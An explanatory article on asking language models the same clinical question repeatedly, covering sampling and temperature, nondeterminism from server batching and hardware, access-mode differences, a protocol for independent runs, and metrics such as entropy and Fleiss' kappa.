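# Asking a language model the same clinical question repeatedly to measure variability and hallucination risk

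## Why a single answer from a language model is only a sample

Repeated sampling tests a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking it exactly the same question many times and measuring how much the answers disagree. Medical researchers use it to find out whether two clinicians who ask the same thing would get the same advice, and to get a warning when an answer is likely to be false. The answers alone show whether the advice is consistent, but using disagreement as a warning also requires evidence that it is correlated with error.

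Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is useful because, unlike a calculator, it may answer differently each time. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) warn in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* that clinicians who treat a model as a deterministic calculator "may be lulled into false certainty".

### How a model builds an answer

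A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A setting known as temperature controls how readily the draw lands on less probable tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out:

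P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each token the model samples becomes part of the input for all later tokens in the answer. A different token usually leaves the substance of the answer unchanged, but sometimes it changes the recommendation.

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, because an irregular heartbeat raises her risk of stroke. She comes into hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Her doctors stop the drug, seal the ulcer, and must decide when to restart the drug. Restarting too early risks another bleed, and restarting too late risks a stroke. A clinician asks a model when to restart, and it can answer "after seven days" (probability 0.6), "before she goes home" (0.3), or "after fourteen days" (0.1).

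Suppose that every answer opens with "The main concern is", and that the next word is "bleeding" half the time and "stroke" the other half. The overall shares could then arise like this:

| Next word | Seven days | Before discharge | Fourteen days |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bleeding" (0.5) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "stroke" (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Overall | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An answer can reasonably open with either bleeding or stroke, since the patient is at risk of both. But after "bleeding" the most likely advice is to wait a week, and after "stroke" it is to restart before discharge. A clinician who reads only one answer can't tell that chance determined its first sentence, because the advice follows sensibly from it.

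A single token can change a language model's final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined individual answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted it and let the model finish the text 30 times. For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the leading final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that point the model wrote "Mia", and the final answers shifted to Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day of a different year. Measured confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. In a physics problem, the answer depended on a digit to which the model gave a 54% probability of being "9", which began a wrong answer, and a 29% probability of being "8", which began the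 right one.

With 30 questions per task, a statistical test found at least one fork, or abrupt shift, in 43% of questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, 27% of school mathematics problems, and none of a set of simple coin-flip puzzles. Some shifts happened at tokens that carry no content, such as an opening bracket. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the same thing turns up in later ones. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model that put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers adjusted the model so that "invited" came next, it counted the host and reached the right answer. They offer this as an illustration, not as proof that the one token caused the change.

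Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This adds more random draws before the recommendation but also more chances to correct an early mistake, so it is hard to predict whether the final answer will be more consistent. Either way, one run is not enough. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible chains, and that studying a single chain is inadequate for understanding how the model reached its decision. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tracked the probabilities of the possible answers through the reasoning of sixteen models and found that chains with the same final answer can take substantially different routes to it.

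### The answer distribution, and what a few runs show of it

The three probabilities in the anticoagulant case form an *answer distribution*, which is the set of probabilities that a model, under fixed settings, will give each possible answer to a question. A *run* is one independent submission of the unchanged question in a fresh session, together with the model's answer. The *modal answer* is the most common answer across the runs, and the *agreement rate* is the share of runs that give it. The answer distribution is a property of the model and its settings, but when the model returns only text, a tester has to estimate the distribution from runs.

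A single run gives a very poor estimate of how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If it returns "seven days", the true probability of that answer could be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.99, and the text may read exactly the same in each case. Confident wording doesn't help, because the model samples the wording along with the answer. If the model gives three different answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two clinicians who each ask once will get the same advice with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. More often than not, they will unknowingly get different advice for the same patient.

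Five runs do better, but they can still mislead. The chance that all five agree is

0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 0.0778 + 0.0024 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.08.

About one tester in twelve would therefore see five identical answers and might report that the model is stable, even though four in ten of its answers differ from the usual advice. Five runs also have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing the rarest answer, "fourteen days", which matters if that answer is the dangerous one.

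These numbers are invented, but Landon and colleagues put a very similar case to six commercial models. The patient was a 72-year-old woman on the anticoagulant apixaban who had had an ulcer cauterised and was eager to go home on day two. They asked each model five times, each time in a fresh session, whether to restart the drug before discharge. Two of the models split three to two in their answers.

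### Giving the same answer and giving the right one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) defines *repeatability* as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions, and *reproducibility* as the closeness of agreement when conditions change. A valid statement of reproducibility must specify what changed. Running identical text five times on one model in one afternoon measures repeatability, while rewording the question in ways chosen beforehand and comparing the answers measures reproducibility. A model can have good repeatability but poor reproducibility.

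Repeatable answers are not necessarily accurate. NIST divides measurement error into two parts. Random error is the difference between one result and the average of infinitely many repeats, and systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value. Repeating a measurement reveals the random error but leaves the systematic error unchanged. A scale that reads two kilograms too high will do so every morning. Answers in words have no average, but the most common answer plays a similar role. If an update raised a model's probability of answering "seven days" from 0.6 to 0.99, the model would become far more repeatable, but that would not show whether seven days is right for the patient.

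The terms for false answers are less settled. A *hallucination* is fluent output that is false or unsupported. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any misleading medical content, and treats "confabulation" as a synonym. Farquhar and colleagues reserve *confabulation* for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They separate these errors from cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception. The narrower usage is better here because repeating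 a question can only catch errors that change from run to run.

### Why scatter might signal a guess

When a language model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it may still guess, meaning that it draws an answer from a distribution that its training did little to constrain. Disagreement among repeated answers can therefore be a warning sign. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns of a vast body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's mathematical analysis predicts that a model at this stage will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The second stage should correct this but often does not, because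 most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them is better off answering.

*PhantomBench* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that the rarer a concept is in a language model's training text, the more likely the model is to fabricate information about it. The paper singles out healthcare as a field full of rare and specialised terms.

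When a model is guessing, its answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has seen many mentions of the footballer in training puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated samples will give different ones. Kalai and colleagues saw this when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the true date is in autumn.

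Missing knowledge leads a model to guess, and guesses vary between runs. The method relies on the reverse inference, from variation to guessing and from guessing to falsehood, which does not follow. Wrong answers may also vary very little. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and ten trials gave only "2" or "3", although the answer is one. A tester who stopped after two or three runs could easily have seen full agreement on a wrong number. In the extreme case, called a self-consistent error, a model repeats one wrong answer on all or nearly all runs, leaving little or no variation to detect.

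A model's answers can also vary when none of them is false. Landon and colleagues chose their cases because guidelines give limited direction and clinicians differ. If good doctors would restart the drug at different times, similar variation in the model's answers may reflect an open question.

To test whether variation between answers predicts falsehood, researchers can check the answers for accuracy and see whether the false ones vary more. Manakul and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand for accuracy, and compared each sentence with 20 further passages sampled from the same prompt. Disagreement with the samples identified false sentences better than the model's own token probabilities did. This supports using variation to detect falsehoods, but the conditions were favourable because annotators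 found something inaccurate in 73% of the sentences and the passages came from a dataset of biographies. The test does not show how well variation would identify a few wrong answers among many correct clinical ones. Farquhar and colleagues, whose semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings across runs, state that their method does not guarantee factuality.

### Where the method comes from

Medical researchers were repeating readings to measure variability long before chatbots existed. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) recounts how American researchers in the late 1940s tried to find the best X-ray technique for tuberculosis screening and found that results depended more on who read the films than on which machine was used. Readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases, and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. One researcher of the period wrote that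 only people who had read the same films twice could appreciate "the hard fact of their own unreliability".

Statisticians made repeated measurement routine. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) recommend taking repeated measurements on a series of subjects. Their example uses 17 people who blew twice into the same lung-function meters. They add that a method with poor repeatability is bound to agree poorly with any other. Likewise, if a chatbot's answers change from run to run, we learn little about either the model or the specialist from a single comparison with a guideline or a specialist.

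Test–retest studies give the same people one test on separate occasions. According to *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability*, these studies assume that the true score does not change between occasions and that the first occasion does not influence the second through learning or recall. Both assumptions apply almost unchanged to asking a language model the same question repeatedly. To limit the influence of the first test, a tester waits hours or days before retesting people, but opens a fresh session for a language model so that the earlier answer is not part of the text the model works from.

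In 2023, SelfCheckGPT established repetition as a way to detect hallucinations. It needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial systems that don't provide probabilities. It remains a standard baseline, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests a version of it alongside other methods.

Clinical researchers have adopted repetition unevenly. In May 2024, Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024) called on medical chatbot studies to repeat their questions routinely, in *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability*, a commentary in the journal *JMIR mHealth and uHealth*. Some studies already did this. An early study of advice on preventing heart disease asked each question three times, and a study of bias in peer review ran 250 repetitions, but other studies asked only once. The commentary's main example is a pair of studies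 of ChatGPT on the American Heart Association's life-support exams. ChatGPT failed both exams when researchers asked each question once, and passed the basic one in a later study that asked three times. This comparison is limited evidence for repetition, because the later study, by some of the same authors, also examined open-ended questions in place of multiple choice, and its title attributes the better results to that format. The case for repetition does not depend on this comparison, however. Zhu and colleagues also give a practical reason to plan the repeated runs from the start. If researchers add them months later, at a reviewer's request, the company may have upgraded the model, and the new answers would then come from a different system.

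## What to hold fixed, and where the variation comes from

A tester repeats a question to learn how much a model's random choice of tokens changes its answer. Answers can also differ between runs because of changes in the arithmetic on the company's servers, the pages that a web search returns, the chatbot's stored information about the user, the company's hidden instructions, or the model itself. Unless the tester holds these fixed or records them, nobody can tell what made the answers differ.

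### Temperature and top-p

To apply the temperature setting, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that each of the three answers in the anticoagulant case were a single token:

| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
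| Before discharge | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Fourteen days | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Chance that two runs agree | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable tokens even more likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

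A related setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.8, "seven days" and "before discharge" would remain, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. "Fourteen days" could never appear, however many times the question was run, so this is a poor setting for finding rare but dangerous advice.

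Temperature can greatly change consistency while hardly changing accuracy. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each exam question ten times and called a question consistent if at least nine answers matched. An earlier version of their study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), reports results for a small medical model on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the share of consistent questions from 88% to 60%, but average accuracy fell only from 71.7% to 70.1%. The share of questions the model got consistently wrong fell from 23% to 13%. At the lower temperature, the model was wrong about as often but repeated its mistakes more consistently. Agreement rates from studies that used different temperatures are not comparable.

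### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same question ought to produce the same text. On commercial services it often doesn't. For *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), researchers requested an exercise plan 20 times for each of six scenarios at temperature 0. Out of 120 outputs, GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. (These are counts of different texts, and two differently worded plans may prescribe the same exercise.)

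Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 0.004 + 0.004 + 1.00 comes to 1.01. If it starts from 1.00 instead, rounding removes each 0.004 and the total stays at 1.00.

Rounding makes the output vary only if the order of the additions changes. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software chooses an order that suits the size of the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes varying output mainly to the fact that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The answer a patient gets can therefore depend on how many other people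 are using the service at that moment. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values, He's team got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. When they used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 matched.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, repeated the comparison with a model judging whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one server with eight senders submitting requests at once. With the fixed-order software on, all 350 outputs matched the ones the server gave when it handled requests one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the verdict on 5. The software made the run 18% longer, which helps to explain why commercial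 services don't all use it.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only where two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On one hardware set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred next token at 32,640 points in a text when the text was processed alone and when it was in a batch of 32. The preference changed at 62 points (0.19%), all of them close ties. If changes came independently at that rate, a 400-token answer would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one, and everything after it could differ.

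The same paper also reports that batching sometimes has no effect. It changed nothing with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens it changed the scores at more than half of the steps for some batch sizes. A tester who sees identical outputs in one trial therefore can't assume that they will stay identical for a longer question.

In clinical use, the consequences range from rewording to different advice. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three clinical prompts to two small models, 20 times per combination of settings. At temperature 0, all 12 combinations produced 20 identical answers when the server was handling no other requests. When it was handling other requests too, answers varied in 4 of the 12. For an emergency prompt, one model produced three versions of its answer, which recommended the same action but differed in the type of shock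 they gave as the cause. Answers never varied for a prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's note.

The effect can be larger when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. When they ran the model with 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, the standard deviation was zero.

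### Six small medical models on two computers

*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, presented January 2026) examined several of these sources of variation together. It tested six medical models, all small enough for a clinic to run itself, on 91 multiple-choice questions from a self-assessment programme for specialists in children's hormone disorders. The best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, got only 35% right at temperature 0, while guessing among five options would score 20%.

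The four strongest models then answered each question ten times at three temperatures. The table gives the number of questions on which all ten runs chose the same option:

| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 14 right, 11 wrong | 11 right, 7 wrong | 10 right, 4 wrong |
| Diabetica-o1 | 5 right, 4 wrong | 7 right, 3 wrong | 5 right, 3 wrong |
| Diabetica-7B | 13 right, 16 wrong | 6 right, 13 wrong | 3 right, 7 wrong |
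| Meditron3-8B | 2 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 0 wrong |

When Diabetica-7B gave the same answer on every repeat, that answer was wrong more often than right at every temperature. Raising the temperature reduced HuatuoGPT's wrong unanimous answers faster than its right ones, so unanimity became rarer but a better sign that the answer was correct. Meditron3-8B mostly stopped choosing an option at temperature 1.

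In a separate test, D'Amario and colleagues ran the same four models at temperature 0 on a second computer, using the same prompt and model files. This computer had a newer graphics card and a newer version of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on the card. Only 45% to 75% of the answers matched those from the first computer, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The researchers attribute the differences to the CUDA version, but the card changed too, so the test can't separate their effects. Models this weak on the subject probably have two or more answers nearly tied on many questions, and a stronger model might have changed less. Still, a clinic that tested one of these models and then replaced its computer in this way would get different answers to at least a quarter of these questions,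 with little change in accuracy.

Other layers of software also matter. In the same study, two standard ways of calling one model from the same software library sometimes led to different options. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that replacing a single component of the serving software changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

### What temperature 0 hides

Even a perfectly repeatable answer at temperature 0 would be little evidence of the model's confidence. In the anticoagulant case, greedy decoding would return "seven days" on every run, so the tester would see full agreement even though the model gave the other two answers a combined probability of 0.4. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output because it conceals the spread of possible answers.

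Temperature 0 can also distort a test score. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every exam question, with one-token answers, it will score about 60% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. If the right option had a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong option had 0.6, the scores would be about 40% and 0%.

Yuan and colleagues advise researchers to do several runs at a temperature above 0 if they have the resources, and to report the average with error bars. Suzuki is concerned with auditing, where a system that can regenerate a particular judgment exactly helps an auditor who needs to know how it came about. Both positions are reasonable, but only sampling at a temperature above 0 measures the answer distribution.

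A fixed random seed causes a similar problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if every run uses the same seed, five runs amount to one draw repeated. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeding controls the randomness of sampling but not numerical differences from rounding, which need a separate fix in the serving software.

Testers can't control the temperature of many current models. In October 2026 Suzuki sent the 70 requests about glucose meters to seven commercial models five times a day for two days, through two routes for each model, such as the maker's service and a cloud platform. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected a temperature setting. Two Gemini models accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. On the first day its verdict changed on 4 of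 the 70 requests through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

Of the 14 combinations of model and route, 12 changed at least one verdict over the two days. When asked whether a study had used at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times in five runs on the same day. When Suzuki reduced the models' reasoning to the minimum, the number of unstable verdicts rose in seven of the eight combinations that allowed this. Suzuki's employer sells a competing system designed to give identical outputs, so it has an interest in these results.

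### Web search, memory and hidden instructions

A chatbot rarely works from the user's question alone. A web search adds whatever pages it finds at that moment. Memory adds details from earlier conversations, and the company running the chatbot adds instructions, called a system prompt, which users don't normally see. If any of these changes, the model receives a different input even though the user typed the same words.

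The additions also depend on how a person reaches the model. Patients mostly use a chatbot, whereas researchers mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model directly. *Challenges of Auditing*, a Duke University study (Pu, Chang and colleagues, September 2026), measured how much this matters. It used 50 questions that patients had written on an online consultation site, and submitted each one verbatim three times per condition. Every run started in a fresh session, without memory, medical records or personal settings.

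The researchers tested GPT-5.3, the default ChatGPT model at the time, through the API, standard ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for personal health questions. They tested GPT-5.4, which was available to paying users, through the API and standard ChatGPT, with web search on. The API and standard ChatGPT gave 600 answers in April 2026. ChatGPT Health gave another 126 in August, to only 42 of the questions because it did not activate for eight questions about somebody else's health.

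To compare two answers, Pu and colleagues divided the number of items that both contained by the number that appeared in either. If two answers cite six webpages each and have one in common, the overlap is 1/11, or about 9%. The average overlaps were:

| Items compared | Model | Two runs, same access mode | API against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages cited | GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Websites cited | GPT-5.4 | 38.9% | 29.8% |
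| Clinical concepts added | GPT-5.3 | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Clinical concepts added | GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Levels of care named | GPT-5.3 | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| Levels of care named | GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 71.4% |

The sources varied widely even when the set-up stayed the same. Two answers to the same question shared only about 17–18% of their webpages within one access mode, and 10.9% across modes. A clinician who checks the links under one answer has therefore checked few of the links that the next person to ask will see.

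The clinical content changed less. Clinical concepts here are diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that the patient had not already mentioned. Switching between the API and ChatGPT lowered the overlap in these concepts by only three or four percentage points, while more than a third of them already differed between two runs in the same mode. Differences between modes in the level of care, such as self-care or an emergency visit, were small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT Health was nearly indistinguishable from standard ChatGPT in the concepts it added.

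Style and behaviour differed more. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and they included a request for more information from the patient in 76% of ChatGPT runs and 54% of API runs. With GPT-5.4 the pattern reversed, with requests in 52% of ChatGPT runs and 77% of API runs. A correction based on GPT-5.3 would therefore have been in the wrong direction for GPT-5.4.

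Pu and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the study doesn't show which mode gives better advice. They also could not see inside the products to find out whether hidden instructions, safeguards or something else caused the differences. They switched off the features most likely to widen the gap in ordinary use. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs. A test in fresh sessions could not have detected such a problem.

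### Updates that nobody announces

A company can change a model, or how it serves the model, under the same name. Suzuki's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash are consistent with such a change. Within each day, all five runs of each request gave the same verdict, but the verdict changed between the first and second days for one or two requests, depending on the route. Someone testing on only one day would have found those verdicts stable. Suzuki could observe the service only from outside, so the cause may have been an update, different hardware or something else.

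Some model names can point to a newer model after an update. Pu and colleagues requested GPT-5.3 by such a name, ending in "latest", so they checked OpenAI's release notes for changes during the study. The name they used for GPT-5.4 had only one available version, dated 5 March 2026. Where a provider offers dated versions, a tester can request one by its full dated name, which fixes the model but not the hardware or the batching.

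### A protocol for independent runs

The following steps keep the runs independent and make it possible to trace a difference to its source.

1. Test the product that the intended users will have. Results from an API do not automatically apply to a chatbot built on the same model.
2. Write out the question and any system prompt before the first run, and submit exactly the same text each time, down to the spacing and the order of the answer options. When D'Amario and colleagues changed only the phrasing of their instructions, the three best models they could compare gave the same option on just 52% to 70% of questions.
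3. Start every run in a new session. In a chatbot, turn off memory and personal instructions, or use a temporary chat. Pressing "regenerate" or asking again in the same conversation does not count as a new run.
4. Pin a dated model version if there is one. Record the model name, the access route, and the date and time of each run.
5. Use the temperature and top-p that the product uses in practice, and a different random seed for each run or none. If the service rejects or ignores a setting, record that too.
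6. Keep web search and other tools either on for all runs or off for all runs. If they are on, save the pages that each answer cites. A second set of runs with search off will show how much of the variation came from the search.
7. Allow enough room for a full answer, and note any that the limit cuts off. Verma raised one model's score on school mathematics from 0.08% to 93.18% just by raising the limit from 8 tokens to 1,024.
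8. Repeat the whole set on at least one other day, and keep the days separate in the analysis, because a comparison between days tests reproducibility.
9. On a computer of your own, record the graphics card and the versions of the software, and test again after changing either.
10. Keep every output in full, including refusals, error messages and unfinished answers, and decide beforehand how to count them. A tester who reruns a question until it returns something usable is no longer sampling from the answers that users would get.

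## Turning a set of answers into a measure of disagreement

To measure how far repeated answers to one question disagree, a tester need only count how often each answer appears if the model picked from fixed options. If the model wrote free text, the tester must first decide which answers mean the same thing, and that decision can affect the result more than the choice of formula.

### Fixed-choice answers

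Suppose ten runs of the anticoagulant question give "seven days" six times, "before discharge" three times and "fourteen days" once. The agreement rate is 6/10 = 0.60, regardless of how the other four runs are distributed.

Pairwise agreement does, because it is the share of all pairs of runs that match. If n₁ runs give the first answer, n₂ the second and so on, out of n runs in total, then

pairwise agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

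Ten runs form 45 pairs. The six "seven days" runs form 15 matching pairs, the three "before discharge" runs form 3, and the single "fourteen days" run forms none, so pairwise agreement is 18/45 = 0.40. This estimates the chance that two clinicians who each ask once will get the same advice, which was 0.46 in the original example. The result of one ten-run test can differ from that value, as it does here, but the average over many such tests would match it.

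Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, expresses how unpredictable the next answer is. With p as the share of runs that give each answer,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For the ten runs, H = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree, 1 bit for an even split between two answers, and 2 bits for an even split among four. Estimates from few runs tend to be too low. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.90 nats for the same ten runs, so values from two studies can be compared only when they are in the same units.

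Normalised entropy divides H by its largest possible value, which is log₂ k for k options. With three options, that gives 1.30/1.58 ≈ 0.82. The result depends heavily on k. Some researchers count only the answers that appeared, while others count all the options that the model could have chosen. The table compares the two for a question with five options:

| Split of ten runs | Agreement rate | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Normalised by answers seen | Normalised by five options |
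|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6/4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 6/3/1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 6/1/1/1/1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last three rows have the same agreement rate, although the answers become steadily more scattered. Normalising by the answers seen makes the most scattered set look the least uncertain of the three, so fixing k before the first run is better.

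*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic assistant, normalises entropy by the number of distinct answers seen. It also has each run list several possible diagnoses and pools the lists before computing the entropy. Runs that all list the same three diagnoses would therefore score 1, the maximum, despite agreeing completely. For lists, averaging the overlap measure that Pu and colleagues used over all pairs of runs avoids this problem.

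Fleiss' kappa summarises agreement over a whole set of questions and corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the average pairwise agreement over the questions. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the sum of the squares of each option's share of all runs on all questions.

Suppose a model answers 20 yes/no questions ten times each, with an average pairwise agreement of 0.82. If it answered "yes" in half of all runs, Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. If it answered "yes" in 90% of runs, Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0. The runs then agree no more than if the model had answered "yes" at random 90% of the time, whatever the question.

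Kappa only makes sense when the options mean the same thing in every question, as with yes/no or levels of urgency. It is uninformative for a single question, and for the ten anticoagulant runs it comes to −0.11. It can also be low for a model that is rarely inconsistent if nearly all the correct answers are "yes", so pairwise agreement should be reported with it.

### Why matching words fails

The same formulas work for free text if only identically worded answers count as equal, but free-text answers almost never match word for word. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) put 100 consumer health questions to five small models, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. The models had to answer in six sentences or fewer, and the comparison ignored capital letters, spacing and punctuation. Even so, the average agreement rate was 0.11 to 0.26, depending on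 the model and the set of questions, and the lowest possible value with ten runs is 0.10. Between 76% and 99% of the texts were unique.

Most of this variation was harmless. Gemma 3 4B wrote ten different descriptions of afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, and an automated grader gave them an average of 0.95 out of 1 for correctness. But the descriptions also differed in content. One mentioned that the disorder often appears in infancy, and another that it often affects joints and muscles. Word matching would have treated a safety warning that appeared in only some runs the same way as these details.

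Counting shared words instead of requiring identical text doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Buskila, models had to name the genetic causes of a condition that produces benign bone tumours. GPT-4.1-nano named the right genes, EXT1 and EXT2, while MedGemma 1.5 4B named a wrong one, GNAS. The wrong answer had slightly more word overlap with the reference answer (0.27, against 0.25 for the right one) because it happened to share more of the generic phrasing. The automated grader gave the wrong answer 0.00 and the right one 0.92.

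### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

The cosine similarity of two answers' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A tester scores a set of runs by averaging this similarity over every pair of answers.

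This measure makes free-text answers look far more consistent. Buskila used a related measure, BERTScore, which matches embeddings word by word, and got averages of 0.94 to 0.97 for the same texts that almost never matched exactly. The study concludes that the models mostly paraphrased themselves, but warns that such scores have a high floor. When compared with the reference answers, every model's answers had a BERTScore of about 0.84 or 0.85, although their average grades for correctness ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A similarity of 0.94 therefore does not mean that 94% of the content is the same.

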